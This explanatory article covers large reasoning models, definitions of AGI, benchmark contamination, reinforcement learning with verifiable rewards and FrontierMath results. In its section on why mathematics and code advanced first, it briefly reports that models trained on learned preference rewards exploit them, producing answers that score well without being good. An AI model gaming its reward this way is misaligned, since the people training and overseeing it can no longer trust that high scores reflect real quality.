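# Large reasoning models and artificial general intelligence: how AI handles new and changing tasks

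## What reasoning models are, what AGI means and what makes a task new

A large reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model toward attempts that earn a reward), to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Such models now solve some mathematics problems that professional researchers work on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of tasks. Whether reasoning models bring AI closer to AGI depends a good deal on how well they handle tasks and surroundings that their training did not cover. This ability has several components, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

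Suppose a household robot can load a dishwasher, but one evening a heavy chair stops the door after it has opened a few centimetres. The robot's goal is still the same, but it first has to notice that the door is blocked, or it will repeat its routine and push a plate against the front panel. It then has to find the cause, because a chair, a jammed rack and a child lock can all stop a door and each needs a different remedy. Next it has to revise its plan, perhaps by moving the chair or asking someone for help. It also has to carry out the new plan, and dragging a chair across a tiled floor takes a different physical skill from putting a plate in a rack. If the chair is in the same place every evening, a useful robot will remember it and clear the way before reaching for the door.

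### Reasoning models, agents and robot controllers

An ordinary language model answers a question one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it typically spends about the same computation on each token whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model also generates text token by token, but it has been trained to produce a chain of thought before it answers. In this intermediate text, which sometimes runs to many pages, it tries an approach, checks a step, drops the approach and starts another. Each line becomes input for the lines after it, so a longer chain gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. The two kinds of model are not sharply separated, since an ordinary model will often give a better answer when a user asks it to work step by step. A reasoning model has been trained to work at length and correct itself by default.

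An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, the memory and the means of acting. The same reasoning model can therefore produce very different results in a chat window and in a harness that lets it run commands on a server. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, since companies often keep its inner workings private and its components may not be separable anyway. The paper acknowledges that, under this approach, a better harness raises the intelligence that testers attribute to the same model.

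A robot controller must turn camera images and joint readings into movements many times a second. Some controllers are vision-language-action models, which learn from robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into motion. A reasoning model might work out from a photograph that a chair is holding a dishwasher door shut, but a controller is still needed to move the chair. That controller may grip well and yet be unable to work out why the door won't open.

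### What would count as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technologies. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's use. The book's description required systems to handle a variety of complex problems and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. Some later definitions keep this second requirement and others drop it, which changes what counts as progress.

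*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains, over some scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Chollet argues that skill is better evidence of general ability in people than in machines. A person who plays chess well must have used some general ability to learn it. Developers can give a chess program the same skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so its skill is weak evidence of how well it would do at anything else. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to pick up new skills across a broad range. Suppose two robots each load nine dishwashers out of ten without a breakage, one after ten thousand hours of demonstrations and the other after an afternoon of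 them. They would score equally on a skill test, but if they began with the same built-in knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

To measure this, he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require little knowledge beyond what people acquire in early childhood. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, raises the concern that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark but a weaker one of the definition, which a tester could apply to kitchen tasks as well as puzzles if someone tracked how much training the system had received.

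*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, instead grades systems by performance. It classifies them by breadth, which separates narrow systems from general ones, and by depth, which has five levels above "No AI": Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A general system is placed at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and placed no system at a higher general level. AGI requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not the ability to do physical work, although that makes a system more general. The paper acknowledges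 that it doesn't list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the level.

The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Levels paper, begins to address that gap. It names ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, metacognition and executive functions, which include the flexibility to change course. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report where the system falls in the human distribution on each faculty, without combining the results into an overall score. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.

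*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) computes a total score. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each of the ten components is worth ten percentage points of the total. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, but stronger models have since overtaken both, so these scores no longer describe the best models.

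| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for 13 of the 30 points gained, as one would expect from training in reasoning. Storage of new memories stayed at zero. A zero there lowers the total by only ten points, so an AI could score 90 without learning anything lasting from experience. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice that favours breadth, and readers who think learning underlies the other nine abilities will find the total too high.

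The battery also deliberately leaves out bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard list of the psychological model behind the battery has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including touch and control of movement.

Forecasters need a definition that can be checked later, and they tend to define AGI by how well it does people's jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because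 it covers every such occupation, this definition is stricter than the Expert level of Morris and colleagues, which requires only most tasks. The cost limit and the requirement of commercial availability also conflict with their principle that demonstrating a capability should suffice, whether or not anyone sells it. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not exclude physical work, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

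A robot does appear in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Another forecasting site reproduces the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One unified system must

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the contestants and try to unmask the machine;
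- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable actuators;
- score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

The system needs to demonstrate the conversation and the model car assembly only once. Assembling the car from a kit takes dexterity and sustained attention to instructions, but the kit contains the right parts and the instructions describe the result. The list doesn't require the system to recover from a change it isn't told about or to improve over time.

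These definitions give different results for a robot that finds a chair blocking the dishwasher door. If the robot worked out for itself why the door had stopped, it would show some of the on-the-spot reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and remembering the chair the next day could count toward their memory component. Moving the chair would not raise its score on their test or count toward the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. For Chollet, it would matter how many blocked doors the robot or its makers had encountered before.

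### Four kinds of novelty

A problem can be new even when the solver already knows its rules. In a number theory problem that nobody has posed before, for example, the solver knows what the symbols mean and what a proof is, and the difficulty is finding a path through an enormous number of permitted steps. However, success on a new input is, by itself, little evidence of an ability to generalize. Chollet points out that a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game does not generalize to new positions, because there was never any uncertainty.

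In other tasks, the solver has to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out how the game responds and what counts as winning by trying actions and watching what happens. Even perfect reasoning would fail without this experimentation, because the player has too little information to reason from until they act.

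A familiar setting can also change, which is called environmental novelty. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) define it precisely for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. A task consists of an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G*. They replace *E* with an altered environment *E′* that defeats an assumption behind a previously successful strategy, while *I* and *G* stay the same and a solution still exists. In their example, an agent is used to saving its output in a folder named /workspace and isn't told that the folder has become read-only. Prior experience helps on most tasks, but here it causes the mistake because it gives the agent good reason to expect the folder to work. The drop in success rate from *E* to *E′* is called the adaptation gap.

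Finally, the physical setting may be new. Chollet's example is a test he credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. The cupboard handle may have a shape the robot has never gripped, the light may be poor and the mug may be heavier than it looks. The robot has to adapt how it perceives and moves, and a slip can break the mug. The task has no hidden rules, and nothing has changed, since the robot has never been in this kitchen before.

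Real situations mix these. The chair is a changed setting in the robot's own home, but in a stranger's house the robot would also face a new physical setting. What counts as a change also depends on the agent. Singh and colleagues stress that a change that ruins one strategy may not matter to another. For example, an agent that always saved its files elsewhere would never learn that /workspace had been locked.

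### New to whom?

All four descriptions assume that somebody can tell what a system has encountered before. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. If an engineer sees the blocked door in testing and adds a routine that looks for chairs, the robot may pass on its first encounter with a chair, but only because the engineer anticipated it. The same thing can happen unintentionally with language models, because developers train them on much of the public web, where test questions and their answers circulate. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

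*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that indicates how much leaked test questions can raise a model's scores. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways and tested each version on six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included three full copies of the benchmarks, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples. Someone who saw only the 53.3% score could not tell whether it came from leaked questions or from more clean training data.

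Test material can leak into a model's training data without being copied word for word. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts leaks by how the information arrives. The training data may contain the test items themselves, or only the textbook behind them. A question meant to test forecasting may concern an event that happened before the model's training ended, so the model can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. The hardest case to rule out is one where every item is new but follows a familiar pattern. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with school word problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can complete the next one by applying a well-practised routine.

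Filtering also doesn't reliably catch reworded copies. The contamination taxonomy cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's scores after training on rephrased test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for such copies in the published training data of Olmo 3 and found material equivalent to samples from major reasoning benchmarks. It also found that training on paraphrases of some items could raise accuracy on other items of the same benchmark, while scores on related control benchmarks mostly did not change.

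Olmo 3's training data is open to inspection, but the companies behind the strongest models mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders must infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test. One approach checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the test's exact text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that this signal can be weak in modern models, where the statistics for seen and unseen text overlap heavily. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. It concludes that many high scores may be free of contamination, but that testers can rarely rule it out.

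Keeping the test private helps, and ARC used a private set for official scores from early on. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports signs that Google's Gemini 3 was already familiar with ARC. The model received the puzzles as grids of integers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but its reasoning referred to the integers by the colours that ARC conventionally assigns to them. Its training data may well have excluded the private puzzles but evidently included public ones. The organizers believe that a model can overfit to both sets when they are similar enough. They could not tell whether this had happened by accident or by design.

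Interactive tests have the same problem. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using models that OpenAI released after the games became public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents. They still caution that a model might recognize a game from how it looks or responds, and they claim only that the public set is saturated.

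Some test designs reduce the doubt about whether a task is new to a model. Burnell and colleagues ask for held-out tasks and an independent auditor. A tester can also generate many variants of each question, or alter a familiar environment as Singh and colleagues do, so that a memorized solution no longer works. But if a model had memorized the tasks in the original environment, its success rate there would be inflated, and the adaptation gap would overstate its trouble with change.

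Unsolved research problems best rule out direct leakage, because there is no existing solution that could have been in the training data. But a new proof may still combine known techniques in a familiar way. Without access to the training data, outsiders can only compare the proof with the published literature to judge how much of it was new to the model.

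## How models are trained to reason, and what the training adds

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model that has learned to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, have it attempt each problem several times, and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Newer models have long overtaken those in the paper, but the paper still shows how the method works.

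### One round of training

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. Each round used 32 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each question. The attempts differed because a language model picks each token partly at random. For mathematics questions, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming questions, the model's code had to pass a set of test cases. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

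The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. It gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass, and that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely and every token in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.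 The same happens if all eight pass. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025), a report on a long training run, describes filtering out both kinds of question for this reason.

Two other terms in GRPO keep the model from changing too fast. One limits the effect of any token whose probability has already changed a lot since the model wrote the attempt. The other penalizes the model for differing from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

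Because each attempt gets a single score, training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. This tends to even out over many attempts, because helpful steps appear more often in successful ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show mathematically that, with large groups, GRPO's average update credits each token according to how much it raises the chance of success. Checking only final answers can therefore still influence the reasoning, but it cannot guarantee that the reasoning is sound or that the model used it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer and whether a second model can reach the same answer by reading it, and concluded that rewarding outcomes is not enough to ensure either.

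### Thinking for longer

R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. DeepSeek did not reward length, but longer attempts were presumably correct more often, so training reinforced them. When DeepSeek raised the limit on an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

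A model trained this way adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. R1, the finished model, uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones, though DeepSeek acknowledges that it still overthinks some easy questions. Users can also run a model several times and take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7%. Voting needs no checker, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

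R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and general questions. To build R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand conversational examples, more supervised training and a second stage of reinforcement learning. It also trained smaller models on text its reasoning model produced, a technique called distillation.

### New ability or greater reliability

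A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it. Or it may now solve on the first try what it used to solve on one try in ten. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. If reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent, it would raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same.

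Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models generally matched and then surpassed them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on part of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. They then tested it on other problems from that set and on a separate benchmark, MATH500.

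| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem on one attempt, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. But on MATH500, that share rose slightly before it fell. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

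A model that tries hundreds of times might reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid chain for five of the six problems the base model had solved and four of the six the trained model had solved. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that luck does not explain the base model's score.

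By contrast, a model distilled from R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k tested, so a student model can learn solutions from a teacher that it would rarely or never have found alone. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, reports that imitating a strong teacher works very well for smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

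### The replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, an NVIDIA study from May 2025, reported that it sometimes does. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found that training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding problems and some unfamiliar tasks, while progress on others levelled off. In *Scaling Up RL*, a separate report from July 2025, NVIDIA used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and reported average pass@1 gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't settle the dispute, because both sides expect training to raise pass@1.

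Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection to pass@256 itself in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a problem's true success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 is already so close to 100% that training can barely raise it. Further training on that problem can still make the model's attempts more alike, which lowers its chance of solving other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds on the same problems, the last 15 rounds raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling total can also hide gains, because some problems that the base model had failed all 256 times became solvable early in training, although a larger number dropped out of reach.

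They also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO's formula would give no update in that case. But in their analysis they score each failure as −1 regardless of the rest of the group, so eight failures still push the model away from what it tried and shift some probability to approaches it had neglected.

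These results are good evidence that the total is misleading, but weaker evidence of new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably ones the base model could solve, but rarely. Asking whether it could ever have produced a solution doesn't help much, because a language model usually gives even very strange text some minute probability. Yue and colleagues concede that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

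Whether training adds new abilities also depends on whether one looks at single steps or whole solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks that the model can already do and joining them into longer solutions. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes twenty independent steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail every attempt in a test that allows 256. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem more than a third of the time. The training only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it could not solve before.

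An experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) accounts for much of the disagreement. The researchers built small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had encountered. The models first learned from arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve given enough tries. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both at that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. When the training problems were too hard, the gains disappeared. On this account, studies that test models on familiar kinds of mathematics find little more than improved reliability, while studies that train a model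 just beyond its existing range find that it can solve harder problems than before. The models and problems were far simpler than anything in commercial use, so the exact boundaries may not carry over.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned earlier. Applied directly to a partly pretrained model, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. The paper suggests that the worked solutions had left the model with little to discover.

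Other recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand ability, because pass@64 for a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of thirty problems, that would be a drop of one problem. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, are also sceptical, although pass@256 for their 1-billion-parameter model rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They rely more on another test, which looked for a signal inside the model that a line of reasoning contained a mistake. They could detect that signal about equally well throughout training, which suggests that the model did not get better at recognizing errors.

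In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in a text the improvement from training occurs. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Most of the ability was evidently already in the base model. But a method that only exaggerated the base model's own preferences produced no consistent gain on these problems, so training had added a small number of important choices that the base model would not have made. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%,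 perhaps because the substitutions kept more of the base model's variety.

The experiments indicate that this training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, that it can extend them moderately when the problems are well chosen, and that it often makes models lose some rare solutions. They don't settle whether this holds for the largest models, because the biggest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of R1's base model. How much the lost solutions matter depends on how the model is used. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that rarely solved problems are the ones where repeated attempts are worthwhile, so losing them hurts any system that searches through many attempts. Such a search works only if something can identify the correct attempt. An agent about to delete a file, or a robot about to lift a plate, usually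 gets one try, so reliability matters far more there than finding one correct answer in 256 attempts.

### Which tasks teach strategies that carry over

A model may also learn to solve its training problems reliably with a method that it abandons when the problems get harder. Pang and Wang built a puzzle to observe this. The model receives the code of a function that transforms a string of digits, along with an output, and has to find inputs that produce it. Several inputs can give the same output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by five, so that 2 and 7 both become 2. A solver can work backwards one digit at a time, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and test them, which they call enumeration. For this function, one random guess in 625 would be right with four digits and about one in ten million with ten digits,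 while derivation would take only six more steps.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 18 functions and tested on six others. When the strings were as short as those in training and the task asked for two solutions, the model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the task asked for more solutions. On the three harder variations, which involved longer outputs or functions that changed the string's length, it used derivation less than half the time, and its accuracy fell to 6% on the length-changing functions. In most failures, the model kept guessing in a loop until it ran out of tokens. It had already used the right method successfully, so neither a lack of ability nor a trick for fooling the checker explains the drop in performance.

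Replacing half of the training problems with puzzles that had exactly one solution nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder variations and greatly improved accuracy, even though the new puzzles were less like the test, which required several solutions. Pang and Wang explain this by how many candidates each token of reasoning eliminates. Guessing rules out one string at a time, while derivation rules out a large group at once. When only one answer is correct, guessing seldom succeeds, so the rewards distinguish the two methods more sharply. Two other changes that made guessing less practical, a tighter token limit and extra constraints on the digits, also increased derivation. A mixture with three-quarters single-solution puzzles produced the most derivation but was less accurate than the even mixture, because the model made more mistakes in carrying out the derivations.

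The benefit partly carried over to ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, the model trained on the even mixture averaged 39.8%, compared with 35.9% for the one trained only on multiple-solution puzzles and 35.1% for the original model. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms, such as the mixture's advantage of one problem out of thirty on the 2024 AIME.

The way training solutions are written also affects how well a model reasons. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a small model on worked solutions to equations, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Some solutions restated the current equation after every operation, while others gave only the operations. Once a solution contains the line "2x = 20", the next step depends only on that line. A model can therefore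 learn individual steps from short examples and join them into longer solutions than it has seen. Models that restated the equation often were more accurate and needed fewer examples, while those that never restated it did no better than a model that answered without reasoning. However, a model that wrote a wrong equation tended to carry the error forward, so Nadgir and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of restating.

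For reinforcement learning to extend a reasoning skill to a new context, the model also needs at least a little prior knowledge of that context. In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue taught their small models to reason about problems set in one context, such as animals in a zoo, and then used reinforcement learning on that context and a new one. The skill did not transfer when the new context had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it transferred well when the share was about 1% or more.

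### Why mathematics and code advanced first

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, so about 5.3 million attempts had to be graded. If a person spent five minutes on each, the grading would take more than 200 working years. A program can compare two numbers almost instantly and gives the same result every time. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases were therefore well suited to this training.

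DeepSeek reports that during R1's development, a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The last stage added rewards from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. AlpacaEval then rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while AIME barely changed. These learned rewards are easier to exploit than a fixed rule, because the model being trained can find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them encouraged such exploitation. It cites writing as an example of a task for which a reliable checker is hard to build.

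A checker can also be reliable but slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 improved only modestly on these tasks over its non-reasoning predecessor. The company expected to get around this mostly practical problem by running the tests in parallel with training.

Developers can make more tasks checkable, but this takes work. For *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA added science questions, logic puzzles and instructions with measurable requirements, such as a set number of paragraphs. It kept 25,000 of 274,000 science problems, after removing those without a recoverable answer and those where a second model judged that the recorded answer disagreed with R1's. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checkers a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of the reasoning instead of the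 answer.

Developers could also use this method outside mathematics and code, for example to train agents in environments that change without warning, provided that a program can check whether the agent still reached its goal. Training robots for household work this way is harder. A robot takes minutes to load a dishwasher and may break something, and someone then has to judge the result and unload everything before the next attempt.

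## Unfamiliar problems whose rules are known

Reasoning models have made their clearest progress on new problems in mathematics, where the rules are known in advance and training with automatic checkers works well.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, maintains the FrontierMath benchmark. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. A model may use up to a million tokens and run Python code before it submits an answer. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, can take experts weeks, as Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an early comparison of three models.

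Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in Epoch's comparison. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's table, which the software company Vellum reproduces, also gives 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, both Anthropic models. About a week after Astra's release, 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

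In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Before that, a model could have lost a point for correctly answering a flawed problem, so the corrections may account for part of the rise in scores, but the other 31 problems didn't change. Two of the 43 are public and don't count toward the usual score, so a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41.

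OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems. In the original Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, along with their solutions. If these had leaked into training, OpenAI's models should do better on them than on the problems Epoch AI withholds. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers it did better on the problems OpenAI had, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it doesn't show whether Astra, a much stronger model, benefited from leakage.

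The automatic check also covers only the final answer. The Decoder reports that mathematicians who read GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions mostly reviewed them favourably, though some found the explanations imprecise. Testers need problems that nobody has solved to rule out a leaked solution, and a way to check the whole proof to rule out a lucky answer.

### Open problems posed by Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. AI systems had already solved some of them, but many of those solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a new benchmark of 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and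 most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

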